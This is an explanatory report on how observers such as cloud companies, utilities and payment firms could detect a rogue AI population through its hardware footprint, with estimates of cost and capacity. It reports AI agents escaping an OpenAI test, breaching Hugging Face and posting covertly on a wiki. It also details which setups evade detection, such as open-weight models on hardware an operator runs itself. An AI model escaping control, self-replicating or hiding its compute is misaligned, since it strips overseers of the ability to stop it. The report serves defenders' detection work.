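# How visible AI computing is on rented cloud GPUs, in dedicated clusters and on scattered consumer devices

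## What does it mean for an AI's computing to be visible, and to whom?

AI computing is visible to the extent that people other than its operator can notice it, work out what it is and find out who runs it. AI models run on physical chips that sit in a building, draw electricity, give off heat and exchange data with other machines, and usually somebody pays for them. Most of this leaves a trace with someone, such as a line on an invoice or a reading on a meter. A compute footprint is the way an operator houses and obtains a given amount of AI computing, together with the traces this leaves.

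Visibility helps with ordinary problems such as the theft of computing time, but it is more urgent for detecting AI systems that run with no human in charge. A rogue AI population is a set of copies of an AI system that run, and obtain the resources to keep running, outside any human's control. This is a threat model that defenders prepare for, and nobody has observed such a population. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 14 practitioners to study how outsiders might detect these systems. They acknowledge that they could not check their methods against real incidents because nobody had confirmed any.

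They published in June 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) got out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. The incident changed the mood, but Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still lists full escape as hypothetical, while counting breaking in and breaking out among the things that AI systems have now done.

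The threat model includes self-replication, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself (model, application code and surrounding software environment) on other machines without human supervision. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), frontier agents have already attempted this in controlled evaluations, though an AI acting on its own initiative faces barriers that a human releasing a self-copying program does not. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they found conflict. The grade reflects the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication, and covers systems only up to mid-2025.

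The other part is upkeep, since copies that have spread still need chips every hour they run, whether they pay for them or take them. This is the best argument for watching the hardware. As Bollinger and colleagues argue, an agent that makes its behaviour look normal still cannot do away with its physical needs.

### Chips, models and a unit of measure

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that creates or changes those numbers. Inference is running the finished model to get output. Both consist of an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done in parallel. A GPU (graphics processing unit, also known as an AI accelerator) is a chip built for that kind of work.

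GPUs differ in speed, so analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server. The number a rogue AI population would need depends on the model and the number of copies.

Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and those chips must exchange data constantly. Inference can be split into much smaller jobs that run in different buildings. A population of AIs trying only to keep running would need only inference, so its computing would be among a growing amount of other users' inference. Bollinger and colleagues cite industry projections that inference would make up about two-thirds of all AI computing by 2026, up from one-third in 2023.

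Visibility also depends on who holds the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on servers that it or its cloud partners run, so anyone who uses the model sends each request to a known company. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that watching traffic to those companies was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." That works for an agent that uses a commercial provider's model. But an agent can also run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own hardware, and then it sends no requests to a provider. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the traces of such an agent visible from outside are close to zero. Their estimate is for an investigator working from public sources, and a landlord or an electricity company may see more.

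### Three footprints and their observers

The simplest way to get GPUs is to rent them from a cloud company, which keeps the chips in its building. The customer opens an account, goes through whatever identity checks the company requires (known as know-your-customer, or KYC, checks), and pays by the hour or by contract.

A dedicated cluster is a set of chips that one operator holds for its own use, either on its own premises or in leased space in someone else's data centre. The operator doesn't go through a cloud company to use the chips, but someone still has to buy, power and cool them.

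The least familiar footprint is scattered consumer devices, such as home computers that an intruder has hijacked to run pieces of a model. A set of hijacked machines under common control is called a botnet. A comparable crime is cryptojacking, in which criminals have long used botnets to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm more capable than July's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. His forecast doesn't specify whether the model itself would run on the hijacked machines, which is much harder than controlling them from elsewhere.

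Eight kinds of observer come up again and again. None of them sees everything.

| Observer | What it may see | Footprint it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Account details, payments, which chips are running and how hard | Rented GPUs |
| Payment firm | Who paid whom, how much and when | Rented GPUs; hardware purchases for a cluster |
| Data-centre landlord | The lease, the tenant's power draw and heat, visitors | Dedicated clusters in leased space |
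| Electricity utility | Consumption at the meter, requests for a bigger connection | Dedicated clusters; home machines, faintly |
| Satellite analyst | Buildings, cooling equipment, substations, some heat | Large dedicated clusters |
| Internet provider | Volume, timing and destination of traffic, usually not its content | All three, unevenly |
| Security vendor | Alerts from customers' machines, known malicious software and traffic | Hijacked home machines |
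| Device owner | Noise, heat, a slow computer, a higher bill | Hijacked home machines |

Much of what these observers hold is telemetry, meaning routine machine readings such as temperature, power draw and utilisation, which do not reveal the content of the work. Bollinger and colleagues sort traces by the access an observer needs. Anyone can use open sources, but a middle layer requires a position on a platform or network, and closed records require inside access, legal process or physical access to the machine. How much is visible therefore depends on the observer, and the least public sources give the most detail. A satellite analyst can publish freely but sees mostly roofs. A cloud company can see a great deal about its customers, but one of the practitioners interviewed thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data for AI safety purposes unless regulation made them.

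### From a trace to an attribution

An H100-equivalent running day and night through November would add 720 kilowatt-hours to a household's electricity bill (1 kilowatt × 24 hours × 30 days). A 1-kilowatt space heater left on all month would add the same amount, and a failing water heater or a new electric car might too, so you couldn't identify the cause from the monthly total alone.

To detect an AI from that bill, there must be a trace of its activity, and someone must record the trace, notice that it is unusual and attribute it to an AI acting alone. The first three conditions were met here: the house used the electricity, the utility metered it, and someone in the house noticed the increase by comparing two bills. The utility has both bills too, but it has little reason to worry about a customer who buys more electricity and pays for it. The bill cannot show that an AI acting alone caused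 the increase, because the meter reading would be the same for a heater as for a GPU using the same amount of electricity.

Detection means noticing that something is there, while attribution means establishing what it is and who runs it. In practice, detection can happen without attribution, as it did in two incidents involving AI agents in 2026, though neither involved a rogue population.

Researchers found nearly 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, that they attribute to OpenAI's agents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agents Hijacked A German Website Months Before Hugging Face Breach*, which relays a Reuters report. The agents had allegedly used the site as a bulletin board. The edits began in May, but the researchers found them only in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Reuters also reported that people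 at OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that it could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not been allowed to review, so the attribution remains the researchers' claim. The edits were on a public website, yet for about three months no outsider publicly identified them as the work of AI agents.

Hugging Face quickly recognized that an AI system had attacked it, but attribution took longer. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to July 9–13 and counts 17,600 actions, most of which failed. On July 16 Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had driven from end to end. The company did not yet know whose system it was. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, reports that OpenAI named its own models only five days later. The agents were OpenAI's own, running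 in its own evaluation, yet according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity only on July 19, six days after the attack had ended.

In both cases, the agents gave themselves away by what they did to other people's systems. Neither account attributes their discovery to a power reading or a GPU bill. If a population of agents left other people's systems alone, observers would have little to go on besides its computing, which is weaker evidence.

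The meaning of "acting alone" is also disputed. A cybersecurity expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* says that people had built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed some of the usual controls and underestimated the models. On this view, the incident demonstrates capability but is not evidence that an AI chose to escape. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers the same events a significant loss of control, in which the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The disagreement is partly about which test to apply. In a September report described by Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel sets the threshold at humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Like the definition of a rogue AI population, this test does not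 depend on the machine's motives. An outside observer could apply it more easily than a test of motives, but invoices and meter readings would not be enough to settle either one.

An observer can sometimes act without knowing whether an AI or a person is behind the activity. A software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that an agent on a consumer device leaves the same traces as a person using that device, and advised defenders to stop looking for the difference and treat agents like human intruders. A cloud company can suspend an account that pays with stolen cards without knowing who or what is using it, but it can't tell anyone on that basis whether a rogue AI population exists.

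### Signals and their background

The extra 720 kilowatt-hours stood out because it appeared in a house. The same GPU in a data centre that draws 50 megawatts would add that amount to a monthly total of 36 million kilowatt-hours.

A standard way to express this is to divide the departure from normal by the size of the usual fluctuation:

*z* = (observed value − usual value) / typical variation

If the household's November consumption typically varies by 100 kilowatt-hours from year to year, *z* is 7.2 and the trace is hard to miss. If the data centre's monthly total varies by 2 percent, or 720,000 kilowatt-hours, a trace of the same size has a *z* of 0.001. These variations are invented for illustration.

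Misuse of rented GPUs is hard to spot because legitimate customers also have good reason to run them heavily around the clock. Bollinger and colleagues found that a rogue agent's use of computing would be difficult to tell from legitimate automated traffic, and that so many developers now send requests to commercial models that volume alone is a poor signal. Downloads are also a poor signal, because there are too many to treat each one as a warning. Bollinger and colleagues cite a count of 8,608 repositories of open-weight models modified to weaken their safety training, with 43.1 million tracked downloads in total.

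Whether there is an anomaly at all can also depend on the choice of background. In November 2026 outages hit JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator within days of each other, and people online blamed AI agents. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a service that collects users' complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million US problem reports in one week, the highest weekly total in a year. But there had been three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. The first figure counts complaints and the second counts outages, but anyone who had seen only the first would have looked for a cause that the second gives no reason to expect. Walker found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking, and the companies gave mundane explanations. Chase attributed its outage to a software bug, and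 Microsoft attributed its own to an old bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity.

A large *z* is only a reason to investigate. Innocent anomalies vastly outnumber rogue AIs, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate (the share of innocent cases it flags) will mostly flag innocent ones. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues about years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically: "we never really succeeded at that." Having people write down the signatures of threats they had already encountered worked better. No such signature exists for a rogue AI population, because nobody has encountered one yet.

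## How much hardware does a self-running AI population need?

Observers can estimate how much hardware a rogue AI population would occupy even without a known signature, because a model needs the same memory whoever runs it. A mid-sized open-weight model runs on two GPUs, which rent for a few thousand dollars a month, while the largest models need about 16. Estimates for a whole population are much rougher, because one copy of a model can serve many agents at once, and published measurements of the number of agents per copy vary widely.

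### Memory for one copy

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU has to read model weights again for each token. Disks are far too slow for that, so the weights must be in the GPU's own memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the weights don't fit on one GPU, the operator splits them across several.

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

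Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, or compress it to one to save memory, usually with little loss of quality. Some use half a byte. Working memory holds intermediate results for all the text the model is handling, so it grows with the length of the text and the number of jobs running at once.

The largest open-weight model in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters. Its weights took up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. The researchers ran the model on two H100s with a total of 160 gigabytes of memory, which left about 41 gigabytes for working memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would have taken up 244 gigabytes and required four H100s.

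Renting the pair costs $5 to $8 an hour, according to the paper, or $3,650 to $5,840 over a 730-hour month. Two smaller models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, each ran on a single A100 (the H100's predecessor) at $1 to $2 an hour, or $730 to $1,460 a month.

So hardware is not much of an obstacle to running one copy of a model this size. Whether a model would try to copy itself unprompted is a separate question. The paper cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which reports no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. In those evaluations, measured capability at self-replication rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

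A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. It realistically needs at least 14 H100s, because 13 have 1,040 gigabytes of memory in total, which would leave only about 3 gigabytes per chip for working memory and the software that runs the model. H100 servers usually contain eight GPUs, so in practice the operator needs two servers, whose 16 chips would have 280 gigabytes left after loading the model. At the same $2.50 to $4 per chip-hour, the two servers cost $29,200 to $46,720 a month.

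Those rents are in the middle of a wide range. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from a GPU marketplace, lists prices from about $2 to $12 an hour and cites a median near $3.39. Amazon's cloud business charges $5.97 per H100-hour for capacity that customers book and pay for in advance, according to *H100 Rental Prices Compared* by the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2025, updated October 2026). At that price the two servers would cost about $70,000 a month. Rents also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise in H100 prices as demand for AI agents grew.

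The number of chips needed also depends on the type of chip. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight H200s could barely hold the trillion-parameter model. If the model were compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fit in one server of H100s.

### The models anyone can download

Open-weight models of this size are already available. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). At one byte per parameter, Ergo's weights would fill 1,100 of the 1,280 gigabytes of GPU memory in two H100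 servers.

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it divides most of its parameters into groups ("experts") and uses only some of them for each token. It uses 55 billion parameters per token, so it needs much less arithmetic than its full size suggests. It still needs enough memory for all its parameters, because the next token may use different experts.

A population running on open-weight models would be a few months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

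The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that its data are imperfect and that poor hosting of the open models may have exaggerated the difference. If the same factor applied to Epoch's average lag of four months, the lag would be nearly eight months.

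For a population that had to find its own computing power, the lag in cyber skills probably matters more than the average lag, but a delay of six to eight months is still short. A closed model could avoid the delay only by copying its own weights out of its developer's servers or recreating them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* adds that the most capable models may need substantially more hardware and specialised infrastructure.

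### One copy, many agents

A population of 1,000 agents doesn't need 1,000 sets of GPUs, because many agents can share a single copy of the weights, even though each has its own history of text. Engineers call processing the agents together batching. Each time the chips read the weights from memory, they use them to produce the next token for every agent in the batch.

Each of the 16 H100s running the trillion-parameter model can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its own memory, so one pass through all 1,000 gigabytes of the model takes at least 19 milliseconds. (A pass for a single agent is faster because it needs only the active experts, but a large batch uses nearly all the experts.) Each additional agent adds only its own working memory to the data the chips must read. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a study of how to plan such systems, uses 70 kilobytes per token for a 671-billion-parameter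 model of DeepSeek's design. At that rate, an agent with a history of 27,000 tokens would need about 1.9 gigabytes, which adds less than 0.04 milliseconds to the pass.

Processing many requests together, or batching, greatly reduces the cost per token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculated that H100s could serve a single request with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at up to 215 tokens a second, using 14 chips. At the paper's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $36 per million tokens. DeepSeek's own service, which batches heavily, averaged 1,850 tokens a second from each chip that was generating output, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Those chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At $2 an hour, they would produce a million tokens for about 30 cents, excluding the cost of the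 separate chips that process users' input.

Most operators could support far fewer agents on a single GPU than the 92 implied by dividing 1,850 tokens a second by an assumed 20 per agent. DeepSeek ran a large, carefully tuned system, and agents carry much longer histories than people chatting. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) collects benchmark results that show how much length matters. DeepSeek-R1, a model of the same size, produced 1,300 tokens a second on ten H100s when it received 500 tokens and wrote 2,000, but only 378 a second when it received 5,000 and wrote 500.

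A benchmark that uses agents is a better guide. For *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replayed recordings of AI agents fixing problems in public software projects, and added simulated agents until the system became too slow. The work is fairly demanding. According to the company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, requests average about 27,000 input tokens and reach 131,000, with a typical pause of one second while the agent uses a tool.

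NVIDIA reports that, at the slowest speed the benchmark allows, an H200 supported 1.4 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, while a GB300, a newer NVIDIA chip, supported 57.5. An eight-chip H200 server would therefore run about 11 agents, and a 72-chip GB300 rack would run more than 4,000. NVIDIA gives the slowest speed as 30 tokens a second per agent, but Artificial Analysis gave it as 20 at launch.

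NVIDIA sells both chips and wants customers to buy the new one. It also tuned the GB300 system itself, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that better tuning might improve the H200's result considerably. So 1.4 agents per chip is probably too low for a skilled operator with older chips. Memory sets a rough upper limit of nine per chip. The 280 spare gigabytes on 16 H100s would hold the histories of about 150 agents at 1.9 gigabytes each, if the trillion-parameter model needed as little working memory per agent as the 671-billion-parameter one and nothing else took up space.

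A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, based on its speed at one-byte arithmetic. At that ratio, the new racks run 23 agents per H100-equivalent and the older chips run 1.4. The table uses both rates, with each H100-equivalent drawing 1 kilowatt and costing $2.50 to $4 an hour.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Rent per month | Agents on older chips | Agents on new racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
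| 1 | 1 kW | $1,825–2,920 | At least 1, using a 35-billion-parameter model | – |
| 2 | 2 kW | $3,650–5,840 | At least 1, using a 122-billion-parameter model | – |
| 16 | 16 kW | $29,200–46,720 | 22 | – |
| 100 | 100 kW | $182,500–292,000 | 140 | Less than one rack |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $1.8–2.9 million | 1,400 | 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $18–29 million | 14,000 | 230,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $183–292 million | 140,000 | 2.3 million |

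The agent counts from 16 upwards assume a large model and constant work. The rents in the lower rows come from simple multiplication, but anyone who wanted 100,000 GPUs would negotiate a contract. The power column is also approximate. NVIDIA's figures imply that each H200 drew about 0.54 kilowatts in the test, but Artificial Analysis measured only the GPU and its memory, not the rest of the server, the network or the cooling. The same calculation gives 0.37 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the GB300, so the newer racks would probably draw less than the table shows.

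Electricity is a small part of the cost. Drawing 16 kilowatts for a month uses 11,680 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $1,200 at 10 cents each, compared with at least $29,200 in rent. An operator that bought its chips would pay the purchase price instead of rent.

To cover an equal share of the rent, each agent would need to earn about $1,300 to $2,100 a month on the older chips, or about $80 to $130 at the new racks' rate, assuming the same rent per H100-equivalent. The lower range would be much easier to earn, but only an operator that can fill a very large machine with work would have costs that low.

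Conversely, someone who found 1,000 H100-equivalents could not tell from the hardware whether the chips were running 1,400 agents or 23,000, even knowing that they were all serving one large model to agents. That range also assumes commercial speeds, because Artificial Analysis based its targets on paid services, whose customers dislike waiting. A rogue population has no such customers, so it could run more agents more slowly until it ran out of memory, or leave most of them idle and load their histories only when needed. Either approach would raise the number of agents without getting much more work from the same chips.

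### Inference in pieces, training over fast links

Ten thousand H100-equivalents could be split into 625 pairs of servers, with each pair holding a complete copy of the trillion-parameter model. The pairs could sit in different buildings or countries, because each copy generates tokens independently of the others. Agents on different servers might send each other messages, but text uses very little bandwidth.

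Splitting a single copy of the AI is difficult because its 16 chips have to exchange intermediate results over fast links for every token. In the cluster that *Think Before You Grid-Search* examined, each eight-GPU server had a connection of about 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. A typical home upload connection carries 60 megabits a second, which is about 13,000 times slower, so splitting a copy over home machines is a much harder engineering problem.

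Training needs fast links between chips throughout. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the weights and share that update with all the other chips, several times a second. A group of chips that stopped receiving updates would soon be improving a different model from the rest.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years. Each update covers 671 billion parameters at 32 bits each and has to travel out and back, which takes about eight days at 60 megabits a second. Training the model took roughly 235,000 updates.

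To train a model over the internet, developers can let each site work alone for many steps, sometimes hundreds, before it shares what it has learned. The model's quality suffers as more sites join. Epoch cites results in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, and it extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a single cluster to get the same result.

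Another solution is to compress what the chips send. *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia, over links of 60 to 350 megabits a second. Uncompressed training ran 13 times slower than it did with all the GPUs in one place, and compression eliminated the difference. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that divides very long texts among the chips. Over a 300-megabit link, ordinary training was more than 20 times slower than over a data-centre network, and compression removed nearly all of the difference. That model had only 800 million parameters and ran on eight GPUs, so the result is weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

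By December 2025, the largest models that developers had trained from scratch over the internet had between 8 and 40 billion parameters, and a 72-billion-parameter run was under way. Epoch estimated that the completed runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models of the time. But the computing used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Extrapolating both rates through 2026 would put the gap at about 250-fold now.

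Epoch thinks bandwidth is unlikely to stop much larger training runs, but it doubts that scattered participants can assemble enough chips and doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade. It compares them to Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. In 100 days, a network with Folding@home's peak computing power could do about as much computing as went into training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

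Some kinds of training are easier to split across separate machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and its developers adjust the weights according to which attempts succeeded. Producing the attempts is inference, so separate machines can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines in this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines producing attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the weights. A rogue population could in principle improve an open-weight model by the same method without gathering its chips in one place. Training a frontier model from scratch would still give it reason to use a large cluster.

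## What can a cloud company see when someone rents its GPUs?

A cloud company can see who opened an account, how they pay, which chips they use and how heavily those chips are used. It normally can't see what the chips are computing. Renting is the easiest way to get enough hardware for inference, so these records could be the best evidence anyone has about a small rogue AI population. But cloud companies check them mainly for unpaid bills and break-ins, and as of late 2026 no general US rule requires them to verify their customers' identities.

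### One rental from sign-up to shutdown

A customer who wants to rent two servers for a month, with the 16 H100s that a trillion-parameter model needs, starts by opening an account. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked what data cloud companies collect at this stage. The replies described no uniform set, but companies normally asked for an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on identifying cloud customers.

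An email address proves very little about who is renting the GPUs. A payment is better evidence, because banks and card companies have usually checked who their customers are. Investigators can ask them for the customer's name, but if the card was stolen, that name will be the victim's.

The customer then needs permission to use that many GPUs. Large clouds commonly give new accounts a low limit, called a quota, and ask anyone who wants more to submit a request, sometimes with a reason. This is one of the few times an employee may read a description of the work. But "running a language model for coding agents" would accurately describe both a rogue population's servers and many legitimate ones.

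The company also records which of its data centres the customer chose and the network (IP) addresses the customer logs in from. An IP address shows where a connection came from, which may not be where the customer is.

Once the servers are running, the cloud company can measure how much data goes in and out. The largest transfer of the month may well be the first, when the customer loads 1,000 gigabytes of model weights. After that, the model mostly produces text, which adds little data. Twenty-two agents, each writing 30 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, would produce around 7 gigabytes in a month. The agents would also fetch web pages and software, which would raise the total, but any company's agents do the same.

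Telemetry would show 16 busy chips and a power draw of about 16 kilowatts. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) say that cloud companies have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to work out how much computing a customer has used. But neither fact would distinguish a rogue population from other customers running inference.

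At the end of the month the company sends an invoice for 11,680 chip-hours, or $29,200 to $46,720 at the rental prices used earlier. By then it may also have received abuse complaints, the only records in this list that come from victims. Someone outside the company reports that one of its IP addresses has sent spam or attacked another system, and the company can match the address and time to an account.

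When a customer leaves, the company frees the servers for someone else and keeps its invoices and login records for as long as its policies or the law require. Those records often don't show where the customer goes next. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, malicious foreign customers can move quickly to replacement servers, and short-lived registrations make them harder for the government to track. If a customer closes an account with one company and opens one with another, neither company has a reason to connect the two accounts.

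The same problem arises when a customer uses several companies at once. A company that hosted one of the 625 pairs of servers in the earlier example would see a customer spending $30,000 a month.

### Why the work itself stays private

Renting GPUs from a cloud company is a form of infrastructure as a service. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this as a service in which the customer can run any software and typically controls the operating system, storage and applications, while the cloud company manages the underlying hardware. The company therefore doesn't need to read the customer's files to keep the service running.

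A cloud company also has strong reasons not to look at what its customers are running. A hospital that processes patient records on rented servers needs a contract that bars the cloud company from accessing the records, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict what either can do with the data. Some cloud companies rent GPUs to AI developers that compete with them, and these developers would leave if they thought the cloud company was reading their code.

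Encryption adds a technical barrier. It commonly protects data in transit and on disk, but a program has to decrypt data to use it, so whoever controls the machine could in principle read it from memory. A newer technique called confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory too, so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud companies can't verify details such as what data a customer trained a model on without direct access to the customer's code and data. They suggest that confidential computing could eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. That would be useful for an AI developer that wants to show it is following the rules, but it wouldn't do much about a customer that doesn't want to prove anything.

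### Three kinds of seller

The largest clouds, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have the most records on each customer because they sell many other services and run their own data centres. But they also have the most customers, so sixteen H100s running around the clock would be a tiny part of their business, and probably nobody would look at the account unless an automated system flagged it.

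Specialist GPU clouds rent out little besides AI hardware. They have fewer customers than general-purpose clouds, and a salesperson has usually talked to the buyer on a big contract. But nearly all their customers want to run GPUs hard, so heavy use is even less informative than it would be at a general-purpose cloud. Many specialists lease space in other companies' data centres, where the landlord can see the total power draw of the specialist's equipment but not how much each customer accounts for.

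A GPU marketplace connects customers with people or small companies that have spare GPUs. The marketplace has the customer's account and payment details, while the machine's owner pays for the electricity, can hear the fans and may have physical access to the disk. The owner might see more of the work than a large cloud company would, but often doesn't know who the customer is. Individuals' machines suit small models best, since few people have 16 H100s connected by fast links.

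These sellers typically publish acceptable-use rules that forbid illegal activity and attacks on other systems, but not running an open-weight model. The rules give a seller grounds to close an account after something goes wrong, but they don't help it identify the customer.

Resellers make customers harder to identify, because they buy capacity from a cloud company and sell it to people that company never deals with. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained that foreign resellers might not track identity at all, which would leave police with no identity records to obtain with a court order. Its 2024 proposal would have treated US resellers as cloud companies. It defined a provider as "any United States Person" offering such a service, including individuals. Read literally, that definition would have required someone who rented out a gaming computer at weekends to write an identity-checking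 programme.

### Buying the output instead of the chips

Many AI customers buy a model's output instead of renting chips. They do this through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. The customer's software sends text to the model company, which returns the answer and charges by the token.

The model company can see more than a cloud company that only rents out GPUs. It also has the account, the payments and the IP addresses, but the text passes through its systems too. Companies commonly keep that text for a limited time to check for abuse, although some business contracts restrict this. An agent writing nonstop at 20 tokens a second would generate about 53 million tokens in a 730-hour month, and the company could in principle read all of them. It could also cut the agent off. A population of agents that relied on one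 company's API would have to stay unnoticed by that company month after month.

Here, too, a reseller can hide the customer's identity. If a business sells access to several companies' models through a single account, the model company sees the text but may know only the reseller's name.

| Source of computing | Who has account and payment records | Who has machine readings | Who can normally read the work |
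|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clouds | The cloud company | The cloud company | Only the customer |
| Specialist GPU clouds | The cloud company | The cloud company, with the landlord seeing total power | Only the customer |
| Marketplaces | The marketplace | The machine's owner, and the marketplace in part | The customer, and sometimes the machine's owner |
| APIs | The model company or a reseller | The model company or its cloud partner | The customer and, within its contracts, the model company |

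Proposals for identifying cloud customers have mostly left out APIs. Heim and colleagues exclude services that provide ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, although they say the same measures could help if governments wanted to regulate them. The US proposal covered services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined," which probably excludes an API to a fixed model. These exclusions may not matter much for detection, since a company offering a model through an API sees more than a cloud company does. Detection is harder when a customer rents GPUs and loads an open-weight model.

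### What the alarms are for

Cloud companies monitor their customers automatically, mostly to avoid losing money. For example, if someone rented 16 H100s with a stolen card and used them for ten days before the cardholder complained, the company might never get paid for $9,600 to $15,360 of computing.

To prevent this, companies use fraud scoring. A program compares each new account with past accounts that turned out to be fraudulent, using details such as whether the card's country matches the customer's apparent location, and gives it a score. If the score is too high, the company may ask for more proof of identity, limit the account or refuse it. The program learns from cases in which the company eventually found out the truth, usually because a payment bounced, and those cases include no rogue AIs.

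A second kind of program looks for anomalies after the customer has signed up, often by comparing an account with its own history. For example, a small business might normally use two GPUs, give or take one. If thieves get its password and start 16, the *z* from the first section is (16 − 2) / 1 = 14, which should set off an alarm. But a new customer who rents 16 GPUs on the first day and runs them steadily for a year keeps a *z* of about zero, because the program has no earlier period of lower use to compare with.

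Cloud companies watch for cryptocurrency mining in particular. It often relies on recognisable software that contacts recognisable servers, and some clouds ban it unless the customer has permission. Mining on rented GPUs also usually earns less than the rent, so it makes most sense for someone who doesn't plan to pay. Inference doesn't raise the same suspicion, because many businesses earn more from a model's output than they spend on chips.

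These systems could well catch a rogue population that stole its computing, as they do other thieves. But if the population had an income and paid its bills, it would look like a good customer.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has been trying to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers since January 2021, when an executive order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule. A second order, in October 2023, called for a requirement that they also report foreign customers who train large AI models. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024.

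Under that proposal, every US cloud company would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to manage the account. It would have needed the same details for a corporate customer's "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it. The company would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign owners, using any method that could support "a reasonable belief" about who they were.

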